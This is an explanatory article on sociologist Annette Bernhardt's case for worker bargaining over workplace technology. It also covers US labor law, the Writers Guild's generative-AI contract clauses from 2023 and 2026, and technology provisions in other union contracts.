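# Annette Bernhardt on generative AI, unions and bargaining over technology

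## Bernhardt's case for bargaining over technology, 2017 to 2022

Annette Bernhardt is a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies low-wage work and how new technology affects it. She argues that workers should have a say in which technologies companies develop and how employers use them. Workers can gain that say through legislation or through collective bargaining, the negotiation between an employer and a union that normally ends in a binding contract. Bernhardt first made the argument about automation, and then about algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, evaluate, schedule or discipline workers, or to help managers do so. Since 2023 the debate has turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to instructions.

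Bernhardt received her doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1993. She began writing about technology early in her career. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists two co-written studies of retail banking, from 1998 and 2001, the second titled "It's Not Just the ATMs". Most of her later work concerned low-wage labor, including minimum wages, subcontracting, and employers who break employment law. She came to UC Berkeley in 2013, ran the Low-Wage Work Program at its Labor Center from 2017 to 2020, and became director of the center's Technology and Work Program in 2021. The center has since advertised that post in a notice titled *Technology and Work Program Director*, with a start expected in spring 2026.

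### How US bargaining law treats technology

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers most private-sector employees, mainly determines whether a union can negotiate over a new system. It requires an employer and its employees' union to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other "terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. An employer may decline to bargain over other lawful subjects. Good faith does not require agreement, and once talks reach a real deadlock, the employer can usually impose its last offer. The duty therefore gives a union notice and a chance to negotiate, but no veto. Firmer limits have to come from a contract provision, a clause that sets a right, a duty or a procedure.

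Surveillance is the clearest case. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, has repeatedly held that cameras observing employees at work are a mandatory subject of bargaining, according to Foley & Lardner's *National Labor Relations Board Makes It Difficult for Unionized Employers*. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, lists uses of AI that might also trigger the duty to bargain: performance metrics that differ from those in the contract, software that assigns shifts, and automation that could change people's duties or the headcount.

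It is less clear whether an employer must bargain before replacing workers outright, and the Board has not settled the question. In *Fibreboard* (1964) the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before it gave its union members' maintenance work to a contractor. The work stayed the same and the company wanted to cut labor costs. In *First National Maintenance* (1981) the Court held that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business. An employer that replaces staff with software to get the same work done for less money resembles the manufacturer in *Fibreboard*. One that adopts AI to make a new product has a stronger argument for the exception in *First National Maintenance*, and many employers will have both motives. Kyriakoudes (2024) argues that replacing a unionized workforce with AI is analogous to subcontracting and should therefore be a mandatory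 subject of bargaining.

Even where the employer can make the decision alone, the union can usually demand bargaining over its effects, such as severance, transfers and retraining. The union is in a weaker position than when it bargains over the decision itself, because once the employer has decided, the union has little left to offer in exchange.

A union can also give up its right to bargain over certain decisions in a contract. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which reserves such decisions to the employer, and the Board has changed more than once how specific the clause must be. In December 2024 it went back to requiring a "clear and unmistakable" waiver, in a case about security cameras on trash trucks that OnLabor's *December 15, 2024* (2024) reported. The contract let the employer "implement changes in equipment", but the Board found that these words did not cover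 video or audio surveillance, according to CalChamber. This rule may not last. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported in August 2026 that a new Republican majority was ready to rethink the union-friendly precedents of the Biden years, and Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported that the Board overturned the first of them the following month.

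Unions are entitled to information that is relevant to bargaining, but relevance can be interpreted narrowly. Bouverat describes a dispute at a Michigan hospital whose parent company, Ascension, was putting patients' records on Google's cloud, where Google's AI analyzed them and recommended changes to care. The nurses' union asked for the contract between Ascension and Google, and for the names of any nurses whose own health data Google had received. The hospital refused, arguing that none of the requests was relevant to pay, hours or conditions, and citing medical privacy for some of them. The Board's General Counsel, who decides which cases the agency prosecutes, sided with the hospital in an advice memorandum. Such a memorandum is not a Board ruling and sets no precedent, but it left the nurses without the agency's help.

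If an employer refuses to bargain, or changes a mandatory subject on its own, the union files a charge with the Board. If the employer breaks a contract in force, the union files a grievance, a formal complaint that goes up through the levels of management. Most US contracts let the union take an unresolved grievance to an outside arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. The wording of a technology clause therefore matters, because an arbitrator can enforce a 90-day notice period but can do much less with a promise to "consider" workers' views.

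### The 2017 essay

Bernhardt set out her position in a 2017 Boston Review forum on universal basic income, a regular cash payment that some of its supporters see as the answer to automation. She called her essay a friendly amendment and expected that some form of income replacement would be necessary. But she objected that progressives, who routinely challenge market outcomes, were accepting the current path of technology as almost inevitable. She argued that people create technology and can change its course. She also thought the debate focused too much on automation, because technology can deskill jobs, make outsourcing easier or change how workers find employment without eliminating any jobs.

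She then ordered the possible responses from less to more interventionist, under the headings of mitigation, collective bargaining and governance.

Mitigation means compensating people for the harm. Bernhardt suggested funds for particular industries or occupations, retraining and job placement for workers whose jobs change because of computers, and a tax on deskilling. Uber, for example, might pay into a fund for every self-driving car it put on the road. She also wanted a fuller accounting of costs before anyone declared a technology worthwhile. For self-driving trucks, that would include the number of drivers displaced, their lost lifetime earnings, and the damage to their health and to their children's earnings. Even if the benefits exceeded the costs, the total would show how much restitution was due.

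Bargaining also involves the workers themselves, who negotiate terms before or while the technology is introduced. Bernhardt wrote that unions' first instinct could be to obstruct technology because they were fighting for survival, and that they probably missed important opportunities as a result. She argued that where unions still had enough members, they should bargain over how technology is deployed.

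Her example is the longshoremen's union, the ILWU, which bargained over shipping containers in the 1960s and 1970s. Gangs of dockworkers used to handle cargo piece by piece, but a crane can lift a loaded container in one move, so containers clearly threatened the members' work. The union accepted them and, by Bernhardt's account, won job security for existing workers, incentives for early retirement, and guaranteed pensions in exchange. The deal gave workers some of the gains from the technology without changing the technology itself. The benefits she lists all went to people who already worked on the docks and did not preserve dock jobs for future workers.

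Containers suited a deal of this kind because the change was large and both sides could see whose jobs were at stake. Bernhardt points out that much new technology arrives gradually and alters particular tasks, leaving the job as a whole in place. Many small decisions then add up to a change in the skills a job requires, the mix of tasks, the worker's discretion and the chances of promotion. It is much harder for a union to decide what to ask in return for one of many software updates than for a container terminal. Nobody may have told the union about the update, and it may be too small on its own to trigger the legal duty to bargain. At this point Bernhardt made the modest request that unionized employers not rely on management consultants alone for guidance on such decisions.

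She also looked beyond existing contracts. Meal-kit companies directly employed many people in food-processing plants, and she thought these plants might be good places to organize. Cities could also grant a labor platform a business license only if it let its workers communicate securely and stayed neutral if they tried to form a union.

The most ambitious response is governance, by which Bernhardt means a share in deciding which technologies are developed in the first place and for what goals. It could mean direct regulation, for example of discriminatory algorithms or of Uber as a taxi company. It could also mean mandated bodies in which workers, companies and the public decide together what to develop. She saw the public money that funds much early research as a source of leverage. She thought health care was a promising place to start, where a "social bargaining model" backed by regulation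 might steer technology toward giving staff more time for patients.

This is why she holds that bargaining over impacts, though important, is not enough. Technology can develop in several ways, some of which make workers more productive and some of which replace them, and engineers choose among these at the design stage. By the time a hospital negotiates with its nurses, a vendor has usually built the product and decided what it is for. The vendor does not employ the nurses, so it has no duty to negotiate with their union. Bernhardt conceded that it was "not yet clear" how to influence the design choice, so governance is the most important part of the essay but also the least developed.

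### From job loss to job quality

In January 2018 Bernhardt testified before the Little Hoover Commission, an independent body that reviews how California's government works. In *Little Hoover Commission testimony on New Technologies and the Future of Work*, Bernhardt (2018) said that research had begun to undercut the most alarming forecasts. An early, much-cited study estimated that 47 percent of US jobs could be automated. Later studies looked at tasks instead of whole jobs. One, by the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that fewer than 5 percent of US jobs were at risk, but that in at least 60 percent of occupations, more than 30 percent of the tasks could be automated. She added that technology that can automate a task won't necessarily be adopted, and that new technology can also create jobs.

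She qualified this, warning of "enormous amounts of uncertainty" and noting that engineers saw themselves at the start of an explosion of progress in AI. The estimates predate generative AI by several years and don't show what it can automate now. Her argument about job quality depends on them less than it may appear, because a job can get worse without being eliminated.

One of her examples was trucking, where self-driving trucks might take over some long-distance routes while online shopping created new driving jobs in cities. She thought the open question was whether those would be good jobs or low-paid, app-based gigs. In food retail, big-city grocery stores were still unionized and offered a route to a living wage, but meal-kit warehouses and delivery services did not. A change in how people shop could therefore move work from union to non-union employers, even without robots. Bernhardt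 also raised the question of how harm would be distributed by race, gender and immigration status, including harm from the loss of hospital technician jobs that people without degrees can move up into.

The policy options she gave the commission ranged from early warning of automation to public investment in care work, but did not include collective bargaining. One likely reason is that she was addressing a state commission, and federal law governs private-sector bargaining and leaves states little room to change it.

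Bernhardt returned to negotiation in *Beyond automation*, her September 2019 slides for California's Future of Work Commission. She listed ways technology can affect work: its amount, content, distribution and quality, how companies organize it, and how they control it, including through electronic monitoring and scheduling software. Her "starter list" of policy goals included the right to organize and a role for workers in decisions about workplace technology. She also offered what she called a first stab at data and algorithm rights. She said workers should know what data employers gather on them and what the algorithms are for. They should also be able to negotiate over the use of both and get redress for harm, and government should hold employers accountable.

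### Worker technology rights

That sketch grew into *Data and Algorithms at Work* (2021), which Bernhardt wrote with her Labor Center colleagues Lisa Kresge and Reem Suleiman. The center had published its first study of technology clauses in union contracts a year earlier. In January 2022 the three attached *Data and Algorithms at Work* to their *General Comments by the UC Berkeley Labor Center* (2022), which they sent to the White House while it was drafting a bill of rights for automated systems. They use the term "worker technology rights" for a set of legal and bargaining rights over workplace data and algorithms.

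Bernhardt and colleagues describe a different problem from the one on the docks. Call-center software analyzes conversations and prompts the worker in real time. Instacart, the grocery delivery platform, measures how fast its workers fill a shopping list. Hospital badges record whether staff have washed their hands. These systems seldom eliminate a job all at once, but Bernhardt and colleagues argue that they can speed up work to the point of injury, make it less skilled, discriminate, or help an employer identify union supporters. The evidence comes from interviews, vendors' own materials and earlier research. It shows that such systems exist and how they could do harm, but not how common the harm is. Bernhardt and colleagues say that the trend is at an early stage and that discrimination, especially in hiring software, is the best-documented harm so far.

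Their framework has nine principles. Employers would have to tell workers about every data-driven system in use, collect only the data that the job requires, and never sell it. They could monitor workers only for narrow purposes. They could not rely mainly on an algorithm to hire, fire, discipline or promote, and a person with other sources of information would have to play a substantial part in the decision. They would have to assess a system's likely harms before introducing it, and workers would take part in the assessment and could dispute the result. Regulators could halt a harmful system, and workers could sue.

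The seventh principle, on organizing and bargaining, would give unions the right to bargain over data collection, electronic monitoring and algorithmic management, and to obtain the information they need to understand these systems. Workers without a union could protest together against the systems without retaliation, and employers could not use the technology to identify or punish organizers. The authors start from the legal premise that all three practices affect the terms and conditions of employment and are therefore already mandatory subjects of bargaining. That is established law for cameras. When only the vendor knows how an algorithm works, the right to bargain over it is worth little without the right to information, and the Michigan nurses had just found out how weak the right to information can be.

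Bargaining has a smaller role here than in the 2017 essay because most US workers have no union and only legislation can cover them. Low-wage workers in particular can rarely refuse a new system or find a better employer. Bernhardt and colleagues still want the same standards in both law and union contracts, and the two support each other. If the law forced employers to disclose their systems, unions would know what to bargain about, and under these proposals they could exercise the new rights on their members' behalf. *The Data-Driven Workplace and the Case for Worker Technology Rights* (Bernhardt, Kresge and Suleiman, 2023) presents the same framework in the journal *ILR Review*.

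The larger aim of 2017 remained. The authors say they want workers to "fully participate" in decisions about which technologies are developed, how employers use them and who gets the productivity gains. They concede that data rights alone will not achieve this, and also call for regulating the companies that design technology and for directing public research money toward technology that benefits people.

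### The objection from power

At the end of the Boston Review essay, Bernhardt asked whether any of this was feasible, and granted that shaping technological change would take enormous power over companies, government and universities. She answered that basic income also requires such power, because someone has to raise the revenue, and that stronger bargaining rights require a change in US labor law. She asked why progressives who are willing to challenge capital to pay for the damage should not also try to govern the technology that causes it.

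This is a fair reply to the other contributors to a forum on basic income, but it does little to persuade a reader who thinks both programs are out of reach. A basic income taxes companies and leaves them to run their business, whereas governance intervenes in product design and investment, where managers guard their authority most closely, and must do so again with each new product. The 2021 framework is easier to start on, since a state legislature can pass a disclosure rule, or a union can win a notice clause, without waiting for the rest.

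TechEquity (2025), an advocacy group on whose policy council Bernhardt sat in 2023, calls collective bargaining the main way workers have won legally binding rules on workplace technology. It adds that labor laws favoring employers, and the resources of employers and technology firms, have kept many workers from bargaining collectively.

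## The Writers Guild agreement and Bernhardt's advice to governments on AI, from 2023

Hollywood's screenwriters won contract limits on generative AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. Their industry-wide contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement, sets minimum pay and rules for screen credit, and individual writers can negotiate better terms.

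### Why AI became a strike issue

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months before the writers' contract expired. Good Morning America reported that writers feared studios would use such software to replace their work. Studios also had a financial reason to replace only part of it. A writer who revises a script earns far less than one who writes a new one, and may have to share the credit, on which later payments depend. A studio could therefore generate a weak draft and pay a writer only for a rewrite. Copyright law gave writers little help because they do not hold the copyright in their scripts, as the screenwriter John August pointed out when he spoke for the guild after the strike.

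The guild wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts and from serving as source material, and to bar anyone from training AI on writers' work. The AMPTP rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about technology, according to the guild's May 1 summary of the talks (WGA 2023). The strike began on May 2. It was also about pay, streaming residuals (payments for reuse) and the size of writing staffs. The guild valued its proposals at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. In its September 25 comparison of terms, it estimated that the final deal was worth $233 million (WGA 2023). Members ratified the deal in October with 99 percent in favor, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

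Because the two sides settled everything together, it is impossible to tell what the writers gave up for the AI terms. But the studios moved from offering a yearly meeting to accepting binding rules.

### The AI clauses

The rules are in Article 72 of the memorandum of agreement, which the WGA (2023) published in full. The article defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content, and its examples include ChatGPT and Midjourney. The definition excludes visual-effects software and programs for "operational and analytical functions."

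**Literary material** is the contract's term for the scripts, stories and treatments it covers. Under Article 72, AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", and text that it produces is not literary material. John Rogers, a member of the guild's western board, told LAist that AI output "is not creative work". Article 72 does not forbid studios to generate scripts with AI, so it is weaker than the guild's original proposal. Fortune (2023) summarized the rule as a ban on AI writing or rewriting literary material, which is true only by definition. Staffing rules won in the same strike give television writers some further protection. Once ordered, a series of seven to twelve episodes needs at least five writers unless one person writes the whole season. These staffing rules do not apply to feature films.

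Writers usually get a lesser credit for a script based on an earlier work, such as a novel. A studio cannot treat unpublished AI text as source material of this kind, or use it to deny the writer "separated rights", which go to the author of an original story and include sequel payments. The credit can make a large difference to pay. On an hour-long episode for one of the biggest streaming services, a writer with a "Teleplay by" credit used to receive $23,216 in first-year residuals instead of the full $33,514, according to the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. The 2026 contract removed that gap where nobody else has a story credit.

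The protection covers only AI text that nobody has "previously published or exploited". Studios promise not to evade the rule by publishing AI text. But if an unrelated publisher had already published an AI-written novel, a studio that bought the film rights could argue that the novel was ordinary source material.

Under the agreement, writers may use generative AI if the company consents, and they must follow the company's policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright. If the company consents, what the writer produces counts as the writer's literary material, with the usual pay and credit.

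Under the agreement, a company may not require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program that generates script material. It may require AI tools that do other things, such as checking for plagiarism. The ban works best against open demands. Because writers move from project to project, it would be hard to prove that a producer had quietly preferred someone who volunteered to use AI.

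A company that gives a writer AI-produced text as the basis for a script must disclose that AI produced it. The WGA's guide, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, extends this duty to AI-generated notes, and the guild's summaries extend it to material that merely incorporates AI text. The wording of Article 72 is narrower. It applies when the company tells the writer to use the text as a basis, and it does not treat a script as AI-produced if an earlier writer used AI with permission. A second writer hired to revise that script might therefore have no clear right to know about the AI use, and an arbitrator might have to settle the question.

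### A studio hands a writer an AI draft

Article 72 gives the example of a studio that uses AI to generate a complete screenplay for a film with a budget of at least $5 million, then hires a writer to rewrite it. The studio must tell the writer that AI produced the draft. It must also pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for a script written without assigned material, as if the draft did not exist. Until May 1, 2027, those minimums are $103,822 and $23,077, or $126,899 in total, according to the AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026). The minimum for rewriting a human writer's screenplay is $46,152, so the writer earns $80,747 more, or about 2.75 times as much.

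The WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) gives the same total and the rates for cheaper films:

| Minimum pay, May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2027 | Budget of $5 million or more | Budget under $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenplay, which is also the rate for reworking an AI draft | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| Page-one rewrite of a human writer's script | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Ordinary rewrite of a human writer's script | $46,152 | $30,273 |

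The 2026 contract adds a category called the page-one rewrite, for a writer whom the studio tells to replace all or nearly all of a script. A studio cannot classify work on a poor AI draft this way, because the category requires an "assigned screenplay" and an AI draft does not count as assigned material.

The writer also receives credit as the first author. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the script, that person can receive the ordinary rewrite fee. When the two writers divide the credit, the first writer's version counts but the AI draft does not. A guild committee, not the studio, decides disputed credits.

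A studio that uses AI to generate only the story and hires someone to write the script must still pay for both. For an hour of prime-time network television, that costs at least $47,460, compared with $31,225 for the script alone.

These rules remove most of the financial reason to start with an AI draft, because the studio must pay the first writer as much as it would have without the draft. Studios could still hire fewer writers than before by using AI to test dozens of ideas and commissioning fewer scripts from people.

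### Training and the 2026 contract

The guild did not win its ban on training. In Article 72, both sides reserve their rights, on the ground that the law is uncertain and changing quickly. The guild can still argue that training AI on a script violates rights the writer has kept, and the studios can argue the opposite. Companies also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use and intend to use generative AI. The meetings are confidential, and the guild keeps its right under federal labor law to demand relevant information.

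In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios, asking them to stop AI developers from taking writers' work. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the letter in its list of policy actions. It made sense to ask the studios because they own most of the copyrights. But their interests differ from the writers', because a studio that objects to unlicensed training may be willing to sell a license.

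The next contract, which runs from May 2, 2026, to May 1, 2030, deals with such sales and keeps all the 2023 protections. The memorandum of agreement from the WGA (2026) amends only the paragraph of Article 72 on meetings. A company must now notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work for training a generative AI system. If the guild asks, the company must meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any".

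Those last two words leave open whether writers get anything. Payment for training was a key union demand, and the studios refused it, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). The duty to notify applies only when an outside company pays for the license and uses the scripts to train a public commercial system. A studio that trained a private system on its own scripts would not have to report it. Neither would a studio that passed scripts to an AI developer in the same corporate group, which matters at Amazon, which owns a studio and builds AI models. The contract sets no period of advance notice, so the guild may learn of a license only after the studio has signed it.

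The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concluded that licensing had become "slightly more onerous" for studios, which seems right. The guild had another priority in 2026, the finances of its health plan, and its negotiators accepted a four-year term, one year longer than usual, to win a projected $321 million in additional contributions. The technology changes much faster than that, but the AI clauses will stay as they are until 2030 unless both sides agree to change them.

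The guild has meanwhile taken up the issue of AI training in the courts and legislatures. In October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. It has also backed bills that would make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. August told officials after the strike that the contract was not enough and writers needed "public policy solutions too".

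### Impacts, use and governance

In 2017, Bernhardt distinguished between bargaining over the impacts of technologies and governing which ones are developed. The comparison that follows, which is not her own, applies that distinction to the writers' contract.

Most of Article 72 concerns impacts. Like the dockworkers' agreement on containers, it protects workers' income while leaving the employer free to adopt the technology. Unlike that agreement, it also gives each worker influence over how they use the tool. A studio cannot make a writer draft with ChatGPT, whereas a dockworker could hardly refuse to work with containers. This is a form of worker voice, meaning workers' influence over decisions about technology, and on this point it amounts to an individual veto.

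The contract offers much less governance. OpenAI and other developers did not sign it, and writers have no vote on what those companies build. The twice-yearly meetings cover studios' plans for AI, so the guild may hear of a system before it is in use, but the studio still decides. The guild came closest to governance on training, because developers need good writing to build systems that write well. A union that could withhold scripts would have some power over which systems exist. The guild asked for that power in 2023, but three years later it got only notice of certain sales.

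It is also uncertain how far other workers could copy the agreement. Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, told Fortune he hoped it would be a model for other content industries. But the agreement's main mechanism relies on screenwriters already having separate fees for new and revised work, a credit system that their union helps run, and an industry-wide contract. A call-center worker paid by the hour to correct AI-written replies has no first-draft fee to protect.

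### Bernhardt's letter to the White House

The day before the strike began, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for information about automated surveillance and management of workers. Bernhardt, Kresge and Feng (2023) replied on June 29, while the writers were still picketing, with *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Request*. Kung Feng was a policy researcher in Bernhardt's program. Their letter covers electronic monitoring and algorithmic management and does not mention generative AI.

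Bernhardt and her colleagues again asked for new standards in both law and union contracts. They considered California's proposed Workplace Technology Accountability Act and a Massachusetts bill modeled on it the strongest proposals in the country. Both bills covered independent contractors and included disclosure rules and impact assessments like those proposed in *Data and Algorithms at Work*. Bernhardt and her colleagues wanted to add the right to organize and bargain over technology, which neither bill included. Low-wage workers can rarely refuse a new system, so a rule that only requires notice and consent would protect them poorly.

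The letter also describes how little anyone knew about how widely employers used these systems. Federal surveys had asked companies about AI and robots but not about monitoring. The best figures for retail came from a survey of 10,000 retail and food-service workers recruited through Facebook advertisements. Eighty percent said their employer used technology to monitor the quality of their work. People who answer such advertisements may differ from other workers, and Bernhardt and colleagues asked the government to add questions on monitoring to its surveys. The evidence of harm was firmer. A 2022 review of 94 studies found that electronic performance monitoring increased stress, and found little evidence that it improved performance.

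Part of the letter is about whether workers can reach bargaining at all. HelloFresh, a meal-kit company, had used software to search social media for employees' posts about unionizing. Whole Foods had scored its stores by how likely they were to unionize. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence shows what such products can do, and that there was little evidence on whether they had stopped anyone from organizing. Even so, these workers were in a very different position from the screenwriters, who already had an established union and could shut down production.

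The letter ends with the larger aim from 2017, which was to give workers a say in which technologies are developed. It adds that this need not hold back innovation, since workers know a great deal about their own jobs.

### Government as an employer and a buyer

Bernhardt addressed generative AI more directly in her policy work with state government. In September 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to prepare California's agencies for the technology. Two state Senate panels held a joint hearing on the order on February 21, 2024, and Bernhardt (2024) submitted five pages of prepared testimony on public-sector workers.

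Her argument has an opening in the public sector that it lacked in Hollywood. The National Labor Relations Act does not cover state and local government employees, so California can decide what their unions may bargain over. The state also buys a lot of software. Senator Steve Padilla, who co-chaired the hearing, called it one of the world's largest purchasers of technology, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). A large customer can set conditions before a vendor finishes a product, while private-sector bargaining usually comes too late to do so. If public employees helped write those conditions, they would have a modest role in governing the technology.

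Another witness, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, described a system roughly like the one Bernhardt had hoped for in health care. During the pandemic, his laboratory helped Santa Clara County match bilingual contact tracers with patients who needed them, and same-day tracing improved by 12 percent. Ho used the case to argue that the best AI supports workers rather than replacing them. The case shows that a public employer can choose such a system, though Ho did not say whether the tracers helped choose it.

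Bernhardt and Sara Hinkley also wrote *What Workers and Unions Stand to Gain from Recent Executive Orders*, a 2024 article for the UC Berkeley Labor Center about Newsom's order and the broader one on AI that President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. They set out principles for government action on AI that would benefit workers in the public and private sectors, and commented on how far the two orders reflected them. They hoped to help federal, state and local governments "model responsible use of AI". Executive orders are an unreliable way to do this, because a new president or governor can cancel them. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

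## What union contracts say about technology, 2020 to 2026

Lisa Kresge, a researcher in Bernhardt's program at the Labor Center, was collecting technology clauses from union contracts two years before ChatGPT came out. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge 2020) includes examples from recent contracts and from much older ones, many of which she found in reviews that the US Department of Labor had published since 1949. She also used academic studies, Labor Board rulings and press reports. Bernhardt commented on the paper, but the findings are Kresge's.

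She sorted the clauses by whether they cover who decides to adopt a technology, what happens to workers when it is introduced, or how managers may use it to supervise them. The paper catalogs examples and does not count how often each kind of clause occurs, though Kresge describes some kinds as common.

Bernhardt found that unions were already bargaining over technology in the 1940s and that some early contracts let a union block a new machine. Contracts restricted the adoption of technology more often in the mid-20th century than they do now, and recent ones tend to set conditions instead. Unions most often won the right to advance notice of new technology. Clauses on layoffs, severance and early retirement were also common. Many scheduling clauses did not mention the software that now sets shifts. Unions bargained for guaranteed hours and notice of changes, which protect workers whether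 a manager or an algorithm writes the schedule.

### The 2025 inventory

In *Negotiating Tech*, Kresge (2025) reviewed more than 500 contracts and sorted provisions from over 175 agreements into three groups in a searchable inventory. Rights and protections, such as severance pay, apply whatever technology the employer uses. Rules for introducing and using technology tell the employer how to proceed, for example by giving notice or having a person check the output. Governance mechanisms, such as joint committees, give the union a continuing role in decisions. Kresge uses "governance" more narrowly than Bernhardt did in her 2017 essay.

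Kresge told the journalist Katie Malone that agreements are becoming more specific and more closely tied to particular systems, including generative AI. Malone reports in *Automation meets arbitration* that some now protect employees from blame for an automated system's errors. Others prevent an employer from turning productivity gains into heavier workloads. Kresge presents the inventory as information, not as model language, though unions clearly want to borrow from it. She helped run a workshop at the 2026 Labor Notes conference of union activists, where participants used the inventory's examples to practice drafting information requests and contract demands.

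Kresge did not draw a representative sample, so 175 out of 500 does not mean that a third of US union contracts regulate technology. The count also gives a contract for a few hundred journalists the same weight as one for a national delivery company. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) notes that nobody has comprehensive data on how many union members have such clauses. Equitable Growth also surveyed union members to try to learn whether the clauses changed anything at work, which contract language alone cannot show.

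### Advance notice

The length of the notice period matters because a union needs time to find out what a system does, ask for documents and prepare demands. In 2018 the hospitality union UNITE HERE won 165 days' notice at Marriott hotels, according to Kresge. Its Las Vegas affiliate, the Culinary Union, won six months' notice from MGM Resorts in 2023, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract*. The Culinary Union's deal with Caesars also gives six months' notice and names AI and robotics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023).

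Notice clauses usually apply only to technology that could affect jobs, and the employer is the first to judge whether it could. AI makes that judgment harder because a system can change after the employer installs it. In the Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*, secretary-treasurer Ted Pappageorge said a system might have no effect when it arrives but eliminate jobs later, and that the union's protections would apply at that point. A clause tied only to the installation date would not cover such a case.

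A long notice period is also of little use if the notice is vague. Kresge cites the 2016 contract between Vassar College and the Communications Workers of America (CWA) as an example of a more demanding rule. Under that contract, management's letter to the union should include which jobs and departments the technology will affect, how many people the new work will need, and when the change will happen.

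### The ZeniMax contract and the duty to bargain

Notice helps workers more if the employer must then negotiate. ZeniMax Media, a video game company owned by Microsoft, agreed to give notice and negotiate in a contract with CWA that covers its quality assurance testers. The two sides settled the AI terms in December 2023, when the union had 376 members there, according to an announcement by CODE-CWA, the union's campaign to organize technology workers. The full contract, CWA's *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. (Quality Assurance) and Communications Workers of America* (2025), runs from June 2025 to April 2028.

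Much of its Article 15 restates six principles Microsoft had already announced, including that AI should be fair, safe and transparent. The enforceable part is one sentence at the end, which requires the company to notify the union if AI or another automation tool "may impact work performed by bargaining unit employees" and, on request, to bargain over the impacts.

If ZeniMax bought a program that plays through a game and reports the bugs it finds, CWA could demand talks about workloads, retraining or severance for the testers, but probably not about the decision to buy it. Article 2 reserves the "methods, processes, and means of performing the work" to the company and removes any duty to bargain over such decisions unless another article creates one. Article 15 creates a duty to bargain only over impacts.

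Article 15 also sets no notice period. CWA would have to rely on Article 2, which requires 14 days' notice of changes to established practices that affect jobs, and bargaining over the effects before they happen. That is far shorter than the six months' notice in Las Vegas. If the talks failed, the union could not strike over the issue, because Article 11 bans strikes until the contract expires.

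A dispute over the AI terms could go to arbitration. CWA's president, Claude Cummings Jr., argued that Microsoft is "bound to follow through" because the AI language sits in an enforceable contract, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Agrees to Union Contract Terms Governing Its Use of AI* (2023). His argument is convincing if Microsoft fails to give notice, which is easy to prove. An arbitrator would have a harder time deciding whether a bug-finding program was "fair", and is not allowed to add terms to the contract. A grievance can also take more than a year to reach a hearing if both sides use all the time the contract allows.

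In the contract, the company states a goal of tools that "benefit rather than harm workers," but it does not promise anywhere in the AI article not to replace a tester. This is weaker than the account in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, which describes the contract as requiring AI "to support — not replace — workers."

### Joint committees

A joint committee lets a union discuss technology between contract negotiations. ZeniMax's general labor-management committee meets quarterly but has "no bargaining authority", so the company can proceed as planned after hearing from the workers' representatives.

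The Teamsters have a stronger arrangement at UPS. Their *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) provides for a national committee on technological change, with equal numbers from the union and the company. UPS must send the union details of a planned change at least 45 days before a joint meeting, and cannot make the change until that meeting has taken place, except in an emergency. The two sides record any unresolved disputes, which can then go to the grievance procedure.

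The Teamsters' *UPS National Master TA Highlights* (2023), a summary for members, described new language that prevents drones and driverless vehicles during the contract "without bargaining on such technology". The agreement requires UPS to give six months' notice and to bargain over the effects. The union can negotiate about what happens to the drivers, but the wording gives it no clear power to keep the vehicles off the road.

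An evenly divided committee can also deadlock. Some of the older committees in Kresge's working paper added impartial members to address this, as the Teamsters and California's canneries did in the 1960s. Members also need time and expertise. In 1999 the health care company Kaiser Permanente agreed with a coalition of its unions to pay for union representatives on the project team for new technology. These representatives were closer to the decisions than members of a committee that meets a few times a year to hear about them.

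### Job security and retraining

Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reported that in April 2026 unions were prioritizing clauses against mass layoffs caused by AI. The Writers Guild of America East won a clause at ABC News that bars the company from laying off current employees because of generative AI, according to CJR's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*.

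The words "because of" weaken the promise, since a news company that adopts AI while its advertising revenue is falling can attribute the layoffs to the revenue, and the union would have to prove otherwise. The promise also covers only current employees, so ABC could leave jobs empty as people retire. The United Auto Workers openly accepted a similar arrangement in the 1980s. Kresge describes agreements at Ford and General Motors that kept one position for every two workers who left through attrition, so the workforce could shrink without anyone losing a job to a robot.

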